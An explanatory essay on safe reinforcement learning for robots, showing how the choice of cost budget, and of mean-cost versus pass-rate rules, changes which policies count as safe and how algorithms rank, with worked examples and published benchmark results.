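# How the chosen cost budget reorders which robot policies count as safe

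## From a robot's logged violations to a verdict of safe or unsafe

A robot policy is a learned program, usually a neural network, that takes in a robot's observations and outputs its next action. Engineers train many such policies by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for progress on its task, and shifts towards actions that earned more. Reward alone is a poor guide to safety because a robot can often reach its goal sooner by cutting through a forbidden area. Researchers who build safety benchmarks therefore also log a cost whenever the robot does something unsafe. They add up the costs over each run and call the policy safe if the total, usually averaged over many runs, stays within a fixed limit called the cost budget. Changing this budget can change which policies pass, and even reverse a ranking, without any change in what the robots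 do.

### One episode, step by step

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks whose conventions later benchmarks have largely adopted. In one of the easier tasks, a robot named Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, has to reach a green circle that moves somewhere else each time the robot arrives. The floor is scattered with hazards, round patches that the robot can drive straight across. Each episode, or attempt, lasts 1,000 steps. At each step the simulator records a reward, mostly for getting closer to the circle, and a cost, which is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 if it is not.

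Suppose Point takes a shortcut through one hazard for 14 steps and later clips another for 9 (the numbers are invented). The log then holds 23 ones and 977 zeros, and the episodic cost, the sum of the costs in one episode, is 23. The return is the sum of the rewards over the same steps. The episodic cost doesn't distinguish fourteen steps in a row through the middle of a hazard from fourteen separate grazes of its edge, because both add 14 to the total. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues also merged all kinds of unsafe contact into one signal, so a step on which the robot does two unsafe things still has a cost of 1.

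One episode is weak evidence of whether a policy is safe, because Safety Gym randomizes the layout each time. Suppose two more episodes come out at 0 and 61. The three average 28, so the policy fails under the budget of 25 that Ray's team used. Real evaluations use more episodes. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs similar tasks on graphics processors, averages over 128 episodes and counts a policy as safe if the mean is below 25. The algorithm with the highest reward among the safe ones then gets a "win" on that task.

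### The formula behind the procedure

The formal name for this set-up is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of situations, the actions available in them, the chances of moving from one situation to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs and a limit on each. With a single cost, the problem on which Ray and colleagues evaluate their agents is:

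$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episodic cost is at most $d$. We call $d$ the budget. Ray's team calls it a "threshold", Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, calls it a "cost limit", and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls it a "risk budget".

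Under this formula, higher return is always better, but cost only has to stay within the budget, so a policy gains nothing by lowering its cost from 24 to 2.

Nobody can observe the expectation directly, so benchmark designers use the mean over recorded episodes. Many definitions, including that of Tomilin and colleagues, also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, a violation at step 500 would count less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. The published scores, however, are usually plain sums that count every step equally.

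### Three verdicts that share a word

The constraint in the formula is a mean-cost rule, under which a policy is safe if its average episodic cost is within the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the most popular of seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Its weakness is that low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

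*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right, which ends both. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every episode. If only the expected damage has to stay at 5, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies have the same average damage, but under the random one about a third of episodes exceed 5 (the chance of six lefts in a row is 0.33) and one in six has no damage at all.

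A pass-rate rule closes that loophole by comparing each episode with the budget separately. The policy is safe if a required share of episodes, say 95 per cent, stays within the budget. This rule needs both a budget and a required share, while the mean-cost rule needs only a budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many requirements in robotics naturally have this form, such as keeping the probability of a collision during an episode below a set level. They stress that such a requirement is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although a limit on a suitably chosen cost can imply it.

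Wachi and colleagues link logged violations to safety with an inequality: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A mean cost of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at least 95 per cent of episodes are free of violations. When the mean cost is 25, the inequality guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

The strictest verdict allows no violations, so its budget is zero. Because violation counts cannot be negative, they average zero only if every episode has none. At this one setting, the mean-cost rule does not let good episodes offset bad ones. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes experiments on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with every competing algorithm's threshold set to 0. It also reports a safety probability for each method, which is sensible because a policy trained towards zero cost may not reach it.

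Point's three episodes had costs of 0, 23 and 61. A second policy might have a cost of 24 in each of three episodes. At a budget of 25, the second policy passes on its mean and stays within the limit in all three episodes, but none of them has zero cost. The first policy fails on its mean, but it stays within the limit in two episodes, one of which has zero cost. Which policy is safer depends on whether a few steps in a hazard are a nuisance or an injury, and the cost totals don't show that.

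### Deciding what goes into the log

The log itself depends on how a violation is defined. For physical quantities, the definition needs its own number, the event threshold. In the velocity tasks of Ji and colleagues, a step gets a cost of 1 if the robot's speed exceeds a limit. In one of their robot-hand tasks, a finger joint can move 20 degrees either way, and a step gets a cost of 1 if the joint is more than 10 degrees from the center.

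Papers often use the word "limit" for both the event threshold and the budget, which makes the two easy to confuse. If a designer lowers the event threshold, more steps are logged as violations. Lowering the budget leaves the log unchanged and reduces only how much cost is tolerated. A new budget can therefore be tested with the recorded episodic costs, but testing a new event threshold requires the raw speeds or forces.

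An event threshold also hides how far a violation exceeds it. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 200 newtons on contact force in simulated household and tabletop tasks. They note that a yes-or-no verdict treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as an impact of 500, so they add a separate severity score.

Fan and colleagues' data show a less obvious problem with adding up steps. In episodes that break the force ceiling, the longest stretch above it typically lasts one control step on the tabletop tasks and four on the kitchen tasks. When a robot pushes a nearby object out of place, the violation typically lasts more than 40 steps, because the object stays where it ended up. Counting steps would therefore assign a cost many times higher to a nudged salt shaker than to a hard slam. Fan and colleagues instead treat an episode as unsafe if it contains any violation,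 and define a policy's safety rate as its share of violation-free episodes, which is in effect a pass rate with a budget of zero.

### The drop at the budget

Ray and colleagues accept that different situations call for different rules for comparing agents, but in their own discussion they rank every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet it, one dominates if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training, so it measures how much unsafe behaviour the learning involved and gives little information about the finished policy. Gronauer's simpler rule also places every policy that meets the constraint above every policy that fails it, but ranks those that meet it by return alone.

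Results that Ji and colleagues published for a Point navigation task show the effect at a budget of 25. The table ranks the algorithms by Gronauer's version of the rule. All the algorithms except PPO take the budget into account during training. Three more, left out here, also failed.

| Algorithm | Return | Mean episodic cost | Verdict at 25 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | safe | 1 |
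| PCPO | 18.79 | 20.48 | safe | 2 |
| RCPO | 13.90 | 24.66 | safe | 3 |
| CUP | 11.99 | 18.15 | safe | 4 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | unsafe | below all four |
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | unsafe | below all four |

CPO collects 71 per cent more return than CUP but ranks below it because its mean cost is 2.44 units over the limit. With the same return and a mean cost of 25, CPO would rank first. A policy's rank does not change as its cost rises towards $d$. Once the cost exceeds $d$, the policy drops below every policy that meets the limit, and any further cost leaves the verdict unchanged. CPO, slightly over the limit, is therefore in the same class as PPO, which has nearly twice the permitted cost. RCPO is 0.34 units below the limit, so a small increase in cost would make it drop too.

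Ray and colleagues soften the cutoff at the cost budget $d$ when they average over many tasks. They report how far each algorithm's cost exceeds $d$ and accept an average excess within noise of zero. The strict cutoff still applies when they compare two agents on a single task.

They defend having a threshold by arguing that safety requirements saturate, so that beyond some point, pushing the cost lower no longer makes the system "meaningfully or usefully safer". A limit expresses this, while a method that trades several objectives against each other has no standard way to do so. They also object on practical grounds to the usual alternative, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation, because a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent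 may learn nothing. With a limit in units of violations, the designer can at least interpret the number before training starts.

The saturation argument is a decent reason for the flat stretch below $d$. It is a much weaker reason for the drop just above $d$, where a policy at 27 is presumably only a little less safe than one at 25. The argument also works only if $d$ is at the saturation point, and Safety Gym's environments come without a threshold, so the human designer has to choose one. For some harms, the saturation point is surely zero. Ray and colleagues open with the example of robots that should never injure people while exploring.

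They also do not apply the argument consistently. When they defend cost rate as a measure of training, they reason that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk, and they prefer counting all costs to counting only the excess over the threshold. If equal sums mean equal risk, a finished policy with a cost of 5 is safer than one with a cost of 24, but the comparison rule does not rank it higher for that. This is not a direct contradiction, because training and deployment are different settings.

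### Policies trained without a budget

The constrained algorithms in the table took the limit of 25 as an input to training. Much of current robotics works differently. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put a bottle in a rack, directly to robot actions. *VLSA* (2025) describes the pipeline as encoding the images and text, fusing them, and decoding the result into movements.

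Most such policies learn by supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust a pretrained model until its actions match recorded examples. Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks; 16 were trained this way and two by reinforcement learning. Even the standard reinforcement-learning formulation in *SafeDojo* (2026) has no cost, only a task reward of 0 or 1. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes three well-known models, RT-2, OpenVLA and Octo, as trained without explicit safety considerations.

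Fan's team goes further and writes, a little too strongly, that nothing in current training or evaluation penalizes an unsafe path to the goal. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a training method named SafeVLA (a separate project from SafeVLA-Bench) that treats the problem as a CMDP with a budget for each safety cost, and *SafeDojo* adds a cost and a budget of its own. *ShieldVLA* objects that SafeVLA's constraint is on expected cumulative cost. SafeVLA therefore has the same weakness as the mean-cost rule.

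These are exceptions. For most VLA policies, someone first applies a budget when scoring the recorded episodes, and changing the budget means re-scoring the same recordings with the policy unchanged. For an agent trained under a CMDP, a new budget can also mean retraining, which produces a different policy. Two papers that both report results "at a budget of 10" may therefore have run quite different experiments.

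## How changing the budget changes the ranking

Re-scoring the same recordings against a different budget can turn a ranking upside down, as an invented example shows. Three policies have each run 100 episodes of the same task:

| Policy | Episodic costs | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 episodes at 0, 10 at 300 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 100 episodes at 20 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 50 episodes at 5, 50 at 25 | 15 | 10 |

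Policy A gets the most done and usually does no unsafe driving, but one episode in ten goes badly wrong. Policy B does the same modest amount of unsafe driving in every episode. Policy C has the lowest average cost and gets the least done.

One way to rank the policies is by return among those that pass the mean-cost rule, which is how Tomilin and colleagues award wins. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning safe policies from recorded data, follows the same convention in its results tables, with safe policies in bold and the best reward among them in blue. The other way is to rank by pass rate alone.

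| Budget | Mean-cost rule, return deciding | Pass rates of A, B, C | Order by pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nobody passes | 90%, 0%, 50% | A, C, B |
| 15 | C wins; A and B fail | 90%, 0%, 50% | A, C, B |
| 22 | B wins, then C; A fails | 90%, 100%, 50% | B, A, C |
| 30 | A wins, then B, then C | 90%, 100%, 100% | B and C tied, then A |

Every pair of policies changes order somewhere in this table under each rule. At a budget of 30, one rule ranks A first and the other ranks it last. The reversals in the two columns have different causes.

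### A policy with a higher return starts to pass

Under the mean-cost rule, no policy passes with a budget below 15. At 15, C ranks first because it is the only policy that passes. At 20, B also passes and ranks first, since its return of 15 is higher than C's 10. At 30, A also passes and has the highest return of the three. Raising the budget never makes a passing policy fail, so the top-ranked policy's return can only rise or stay the same.

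Two policies can swap places in this way only if one has both the higher return and the higher mean cost. The policy with the lower mean cost ranks higher while it alone passes, and the one with the higher return ranks higher once both pass, so a pair can swap at most once as the budget rises. If the policy with the higher return has a mean cost that is no higher, it passes whenever the other does and stays ahead. In the Safety-Gymnasium results above, for instance, RCPO could not come first at any budget because PCPO has a higher return and a lower mean cost.

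Published averages for trained agents also show the top-ranked algorithm changing as the cost limit rises. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained five algorithms on a small task in which the agent earns more the closer it gets to a point inside a forbidden zone. They used a cost limit of 5 and highlighted the highest return within it. On the second of their four difficulty levels, that was SAC-Lag, with a return of −13.7 and a mean cost of 3.32. Applying other limits to the same averages would put WCSAC first at 0.4, SAC-LB first at 1, and TRPO-Lag first at 10, although they report that TRPO-Lag ignores the forbidden zone and moves straight through it. CPO would not rank first at any limit. Because the agents were all trained with a target of 5, this comparison shows only how the limit used for scoring affects the ranking.

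At every budget, C has the lowest mean cost (15), followed by B (20) and A (30). Normalized cost gives the same order because it divides all three means by the same positive number. The order by return (A, B, C) is also fixed. The mean-cost rule ranks policies within the budget by return and the rest by mean cost, so the budget determines which order applies to each policy. At a budget of 15, the ranking matches the order by mean cost, and from 30 upwards it matches the order by return. The reversal therefore comes entirely from the pass/fail cut. A table of mean cost and return without a verdict would contain no reversals, but it would not identify a best policy either.

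### The cost curves cross

The pass-rate column depends on the budget and each policy's episode costs, not on return. Plotting a policy's pass rate against the budget gives its cost-distribution curve. A's curve starts at 90 per cent, because 90 episodes have no cost, and stays there until it reaches 100 per cent at a budget of 300. B's curve is at zero until it jumps to 100 at 20. C's curve rises to 50 per cent at 5 and to 100 at 25. Two policies change order wherever their curves cross. B's curve crosses both of the others at 20, and C's crosses A's at 25. Curves with more steps can cross many times, so a pair of policies can swap back and forth as the budget rises, which cannot happen under the mean-cost rule.

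For the mean-cost rule, the evaluator averages the episode costs and then compares the result with the budget. For the pass rate, the evaluator marks each episode as within or over budget before averaging, so changing the budget changes the numbers being averaged. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on training methods that are sensitive to rare high costs, covers both cases with a formula that applies a function to each episode's total cost and then takes the average. If the function leaves the cost unchanged, the result is the mean cost. If it is a step from 0 to 1 just above the budget, the result is the share of episodes that fail. Functions between these two penalize large totals more than proportionally.

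### When the order by pass rate cannot reverse

Write $F_i(d)$ for the share of policy $i$'s episodes with a cost of at most $d$, which is its pass rate at budget $d$. Two policies $i$ and $j$ never swap places by pass rate exactly when one curve lies at or above the other everywhere, for example when

$$F_i(d) \ge F_j(d) \quad \text{for every budget } d.$$

A reversal needs one budget at which $i$ has the strictly higher pass rate and another at which $j$ does. If $i$'s pass rate is at least $j$'s at every budget, $j$ is never strictly higher, so no reversal can occur. If neither curve lies at or above the other everywhere, then $i$ is strictly below $j$ at some budget and strictly above it at another, which is a reversal.

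Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the textbook definition, in which the variable with the lower curve is dominant because it tends to take larger values. Larger values are better for rewards but worse for costs, so the safer policy here is the one with the higher curve.

Equivalently, policy $i$ dominates policy $j$ exactly when, with each policy's 100 episodes sorted from lowest to highest cost, $i$'s cost is no higher than $j$'s at every position. (If $i$ dominates and the budget equals $j$'s $k$-th lowest cost, at least $k$ of $j$'s episodes pass, so at least $k$ of $i$'s do too, and $i$'s $k$-th lowest cost must be within the budget. The converse has a similarly short proof.) Because its cost is no higher at any position, a dominating policy also has a mean cost no higher than the other policy's,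 both over all episodes and over the tenth with the highest costs.

A lower mean cost does not imply dominance. C has the lowest mean cost of the three policies but dominates neither A nor B. If two policies have the same mean cost but different curves, the curves must cross. Otherwise, one policy's list of costs would be nowhere higher than the other's, and since the totals are equal, the lists would be identical. The two policies look tied by mean cost, but their ranking by pass rate must reverse as the budget changes.

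Checking for dominance takes one plot, which shows whether one curve stays below the other throughout. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) recommends this check for comparing runs of learning algorithms. Many pairs fail the test, including every pair of policies in the invented example. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, train language models to have lower costs than a reference model across the whole distribution. They note that dominance is only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs incomparable, so they use a softer measure that adds up the gaps between the two models' sorted costs.

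Economists met the same problem when measuring poverty. The headcount ratio is the share of people with incomes at or below the poverty line. *Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson, 2006) points out that this is the height of the income curve at that line, just as a pass rate is the height of a cost curve at the budget. *On the Measurement of Poverty* (Atkinson, 1987) plots the income curves for the United States, using poverty lines from 50% to 150% of the official one. The 1982 curve lay above those for 1974 and 1979 throughout this range, so poverty was higher in 1982 whichever line was used. The curves for 1974 and 1979 crossed at the official line, so a slightly lower line would have shown more poverty in 1979 and a slightly higher one more in 1974.

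Atkinson's remedy was to require agreement only over the range of poverty lines that people could reasonably defend. For robots, that means comparing the curves only over the budgets that are defensible for a given use. If those budgets run from 25 to 100, B and C tie and both beat A throughout, so the crossings at 20 and 25 no longer matter. If they run from 0 to 19, A beats both throughout.

Atkinson also found that a different measure could settle comparisons that the headcount could not. Measured by how far the poor fell below the line, poverty rose between 1974 and 1979 for a range of lines on both sides of the official one. The equivalent measure for robots is the average overrun, which is the amount by which episodes exceed the budget, averaged over all episodes, with those within budget counted as zero. At a budget of 10, the average overruns of A, B and C are 29, 10 and 7.5, and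 at 22 they are 27.8, 0 and 1.5. By this measure, A is the worst of the three at every budget below 300, although it had the best pass rate at 10. B and C still swap places at a budget of 15.

### Rare severe cost against frequent mild cost

A and B are an extreme case of a common contrast. One policy has a severe cost $S$ in a small share $q$ of its episodes and no cost in the rest, while the other has a mild cost $m$, smaller than $S$, in every episode. At budgets below $m$, the first policy has a pass rate of $1-q$ and the second has zero. At budgets from $m$ up to $S$, the first still has $1-q$ but the second has 100 per cent. The curves cross at $m$ whatever the sizes of $q$ and $S$, and whichever policy has the higher mean cost. Making A's bad episodes ten times worse would not change its pass rate at a budget of 10.

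The curves cross only because the mild policy has fewer clean episodes. A policy with 95 episodes at zero and five at 20 would dominate A, because it is clean more often and its worst episodes are milder. The curves cross whenever the rarely severe policy has both more clean episodes and the highest-cost single episode.

Comparing mean costs obscures this trade-off. When each policy's 100 episodes are sorted by cost, A costs 20 less than B at 90 ranks and 280 more at the other ten. The 90 lower costs reduce A's mean by 18 relative to B's, and the ten higher costs raise it by 28. The means, 30 for A and 20 for B, show only the net difference of 10. Eckel and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost treats "infrequent severe cost events as equal to frequent mild ones".

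Some trained agents have cost distributions like A's. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and reported the overall mean cost and the average cost of the worst ten episodes. The two figures are equal if every episode has the same cost, as they are for B. The worst-ten average is ten times the mean if all the cost falls in those episodes, as it is for A (300 against 30). In a task where the robot has to push a box to a goal past hazards, one of their algorithms had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204, so the other ninety episodes must have had almost no cost. At the paper's budget of 25, this algorithm is safe on average, but its worst-tenth average is eight times the limit. Its return was about zero, though, so it was hardly pushing the box. The same algorithm controlling a four-legged runner under a speed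 limit had a mean and a worst-tenth average of 0.9 each.

The results on a simpler navigation task show both causes of reversal in one pair of algorithms. CPO had a mean cost of 19 and a return of 2.9, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 47 and a return of 25.7. With a budget of 25, only CPO passes. With a budget of 47 or a little more, TRPO-Lagrangian would also pass and would rank higher, with almost nine times the return. But although CPO had the lower mean cost, its cost in the worst tenth was higher, at 139 against 110. If each algorithm's figures came from a single policy, neither policy could dominate the other and their curves would have to cross. The figures are averages over three training runs per algorithm, so a crossing is likely but not proven for any particular pair of runs.

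### Whether a reversal is a defect

A defender of fixed budgets can reply that we should expect the ranking to change with the budget. Budgets of 10 and 30 represent different requirements, and the same policy need not be best for both. A cleaning robot that strays onto a wet floor for 30 steps is a nuisance, but a hospital robot that spends 30 steps in a sterile area may be useless.

A designer who knows the requirement should use it and ignore the ranking at other budgets. Researchers who compare classifiers, such as programs that flag fraud, have long put off choosing one when they don't know in advance what each kind of error will cost. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes a method that keeps every classifier that could be the best under some set of conditions until the conditions are known. Similarly, someone using the mean-cost rule should keep A, B and C, because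 each ranks first at some budget, but could discard RCPO when PCPO is available.

The reply works only if the reader knows which requirement the budget stands for. If a benchmark ranks policies at a budget of 30 without explaining why it uses 30, readers can't tell whether the ranking fits their application. A reader whose application tolerates a mean cost of 22 would pick A from that ranking, even though A exceeds that limit. Anyone who sets the budget after seeing the results can also choose the winner, by setting it to 15 for C, 20 for B, or 30 for A.

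Different requirements also can't explain the reversals caused by small changes in the budget. By pass rate, C is last at a budget of 24 and tied for first at 25. Under the mean-cost rule, A fails at 29 and wins at 30. Few real requirements distinguish 29 steps in a hazard from 30. Some limits are sharp, though. Atkinson reports a similar disagreement over poverty, between those who think hardship changes gradually around the poverty line and those who regard a minimum income as a right that a person either has or lacks. A designer who believes that harm begins abruptly at the 30th step can defend a sharp limit there, but has to argue for it.

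The statistician Arthur Bowley, who drew one of the early British poverty lines, called it "arbitrary, but intelligible". In 1920 he gave evidence for the employers at an inquiry into dockers' pay, based on a minimum basket of goods. The union leader Ernest Bevin bought the recommended diet, brought a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread into court on a plate, and asked whether that was enough breakfast for a man who carried sacks of grain all day. Bevin could attack the line because Bowley had listed what it covered. A cost budget stated only as 25 gives critics no such details to dispute.

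## Policies retrained for each budget

The reversals so far came from scoring the same policies against different budgets. When an algorithm also uses the budget as a training target, each new budget produces a new policy, so a sweep over budgets compares algorithms rather than fixed policies.

### How the budget enters training

A widely used method relies on a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, which acts as a price in reward for each unit of cost. The agent learns to maximize its return minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, because the method adjusts the price during training:

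$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Here $J_C$ is the current policy's mean episodic cost, $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a small step size. In each round, the training program runs the policy for a batch of episodes, averages their costs to get $J_C$ and subtracts $d$. The Lagrange multiplier rises in proportion to the excess if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under, but never below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward violations. The program then trains the policy with the new multiplier.

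Suppose that on some invented task, a policy trained at price $\lambda$ settles at a mean cost of $50 - 10\lambda$, and that $\eta$ is 0.05. Two training runs differ only in their budget:

| Round | Price, $d=25$ | Mean cost, $d=25$ | Price, $d=10$ | Mean cost, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 37.5 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 31.3 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 28.1 | 3.5 | 15 |
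| Eventually | 2.5 | 25 | 4 | 10 |

In the first round with $d=25$, the excess is 25, so the penalty weight rises by 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 and the cost falls to 37.5. Every later round halves the remaining excess. With $d=10$, the policy has a cost of 20 after two rounds, which would meet a budget of 25, but the penalty weight keeps rising as the cost falls toward 10.

The policies behave this way if the best return available at mean cost $C$ is $100 - (50-C)^2/20$. The first run then ends with a return of 68.75 and the second with a return of 20. The multiplier settles at the slope of the curve of return against cost, which is 2.5 units of return per unit of cost at a cost of 25 and 4 at a cost of 10. A budget above 50 has no effect, because the multiplier stays at zero and training produces the same policy as it would without a constraint.

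Real runs are less smooth, partly because a large step overshoots. With $\eta = 0.15$ and $d = 25$, the mean cost goes from 50 to 12.5, then to 31.3, then to 21.9. A policy saved after the first or third round is therefore safe, but one saved after the second is not. A variant called PID, borrowed from industrial control, damps these swings by setting the penalty weight from the current excess, the accumulated excess and the rate at which the cost is rising.

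### What one limit could show in 2019

Ray and colleagues trained their Safety Gym baselines for a budget of 25 and compared them with PPO, which ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier to PPO, nearly met the constraint but collected only 0.24 of the unconstrained return. CPO (constrained policy optimization), which is designed to keep each policy update within the limit instead of maintaining a multiplier during training, collected 0.784 of the unconstrained return but broke the constraint.

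PPO-Lagrangian ranks above CPO at a cost budget of 25. Raising the limit to CPO's actual cost without retraining either policy would let CPO pass, with more than three times PPO-Lagrangian's return.

The old scores don't predict the results of retraining both algorithms for the looser limit. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty on cost would fall and its return would probably rise. With a limit above the cost of unconstrained PPO, the penalty should fall to zero and the return should be about 1.0, which is higher than CPO's 0.784. The threefold gap therefore applies only to the two sets of policies trained for a limit of 25. Passing a looser limit also wouldn't show that CPO controls its cost, because an algorithm that misses its target may still pass a limit above its usual cost. Testing control requires changing the target and checking whether the cost changes with it.

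### Eight tasks at many prices

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot has to avoid hazards while it circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, the simulated legged robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have to move forward fast without breaking a speed limit.

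For each task, they first trained PPO with the penalty weight on cost fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds (independent training runs) per value. Plotting mean return against mean cost for each weight gives an empirical version of the invented curve above. The steeper this frontier is, the more a slightly tighter cost limit reduces return.

The same cost budget can be very restrictive on one task and hardly restrictive at all on another. On the circling task, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, while on the button task the slope is about the same everywhere. Hopper's frontier is steep up to about 25, flatter between 25 and about 300, and steep again above that. The penalty per unit of cost that the team picked as best for a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 on the pushing task to 4.33 on the button task.

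These comparisons work within a task, but a frontier's steepness also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make any frontier 100 times steeper without changing what any robot does. Returns on the velocity tasks run into the thousands, so the generally steeper frontiers on those tasks don't support the conclusion by Spoor and colleagues that they are more restrictive than the navigation tasks.

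The team then compared three ways of setting the Lagrange multiplier: the best fixed value from the frontier, the update rule above (which they call gradient ascent), and PID. They tested each at two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. The table gives the method with the highest return among those whose mean cost met the limit, with that return in brackets. It also gives the limits that the team recommends for future work.

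| Task | Best at the tighter limit | Best at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | fixed price (43.4) | PID (46.1) | 20, 150 |
| Goal | gradient ascent (6.6) | none passes | 15, 40 |
| Button | gradient ascent (0.5) | PID (5.4) | 50, 150 |
| Push | gradient ascent (0.6) | PID (5.5) | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | gradient ascent (1,683) | PID (1,713) | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | gradient ascent (3,128) | gradient ascent (3,400) | 5, 400 |
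| HalfCheetah | PID (2,965) | fixed price (4,089) | 5, 400 |
| Ant | PID (3,332) | gradient ascent (2,727) | 5, 400 |

Walker2d is the only task where the same update method wins at both cost limits. Gradient ascent wins five tasks at the tighter limit and two at the looser one, while PID's wins rise from two to four. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update method is consistently best and that the ranking depends strongly on the chosen limit.

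Retraining also makes it possible for a method to pass at one budget and fail at a higher one, which can't happen with re-scoring. On the button task, gradient ascent passes at a budget of 10, with a mean cost of 7.8, but fails at 25, with a mean cost of 26.7. PID fails at 10 and passes at 25. The winner's return can also fall as the budget rises, as it does on Ant, from 3,332 at a budget of 25 to 2,727 at 400. The PID policies trained for 25 had a mean cost of 18.6, so they would also have passed at 400 and beaten every passing method trained for that budget.

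On the goal task, all three methods trained for a budget of 25 exceed that budget, two of them by about half a unit, with returns of 23 to 25. Gradient ascent trained for 10 has a mean cost of 9.1 and would pass at 25, but its return is only 6.6. A designer who needs to pass at 25 might do best to train for 23 or 24. The team also raises this possibility, because a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that break it.

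Some of the reshuffling is surely noise. On Hopper, the two leading methods at a limit of 400 differ by 31 points of return, and each varies by 140 or more between seeds. Two limits per task are also too few to separate the effect of the frontier's slope from other differences between the runs. The evidence on how closely each method hit its target is a little clearer. Gradient ascent's mean cost was between 78 and 111 per cent of the limit in all 16 settings. PID's ranged from 41 to 275 per cent, though the team tried only one set of PID parameters, with the derivative term switched off.

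A looser limit may also fail to increase return. On Hopper, gradient ascent had a return of 1,683 at both limits, but its mean cost rose from 25 at the tighter limit to 358 at the looser one. That fits the flat middle of Hopper's frontier.

The recommended limits for each task include at least one value in a steep region of the frontier and one in a flatter region. A limit of 25 isn't recommended for any task. Of the recommended values, the team compared the three methods only at 10 for pushing and 400 for the velocity tasks. The frontiers describe what PPO achieves rather than the best possible results. On Hopper at a limit of 25, gradient ascent collected 30 per cent more return than the supposedly optimal fixed Lagrange multiplier. A preliminary run with another algorithm, SAC, gave a different frontier on the circling task.

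This took 2,480 training runs, each using about 23 hours of processor time, whereas re-scoring the finished policies at another limit would have used almost no processor time.

### A sweep on a robot piano

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep over more limits with fewer runs. In its benchmark, one to five simulated robot hands play piano pieces. The sweep used a task in which four hands play together and a cost accrues whenever the motors draw more power than a reference level. The benchmark's default budget for this task is 14.4 per episode. The team trained two algorithms, CPO and CUP, for limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three seeds per limit and five million steps per run. CUP first improves the policy and then projects it back towards the constraint.

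The F1 score measures how well the hands played, and is high only if they press most of the right keys and few wrong ones. As expected, CPO had lower reward and F1 at the two stricter limits than at the two looser ones. CUP did not improve consistently as the limit rose, and its final F1 was lowest at 144, the loosest limit. When trained for the 4.32 limit, both algorithms finished with mean costs above it, so neither would pass.

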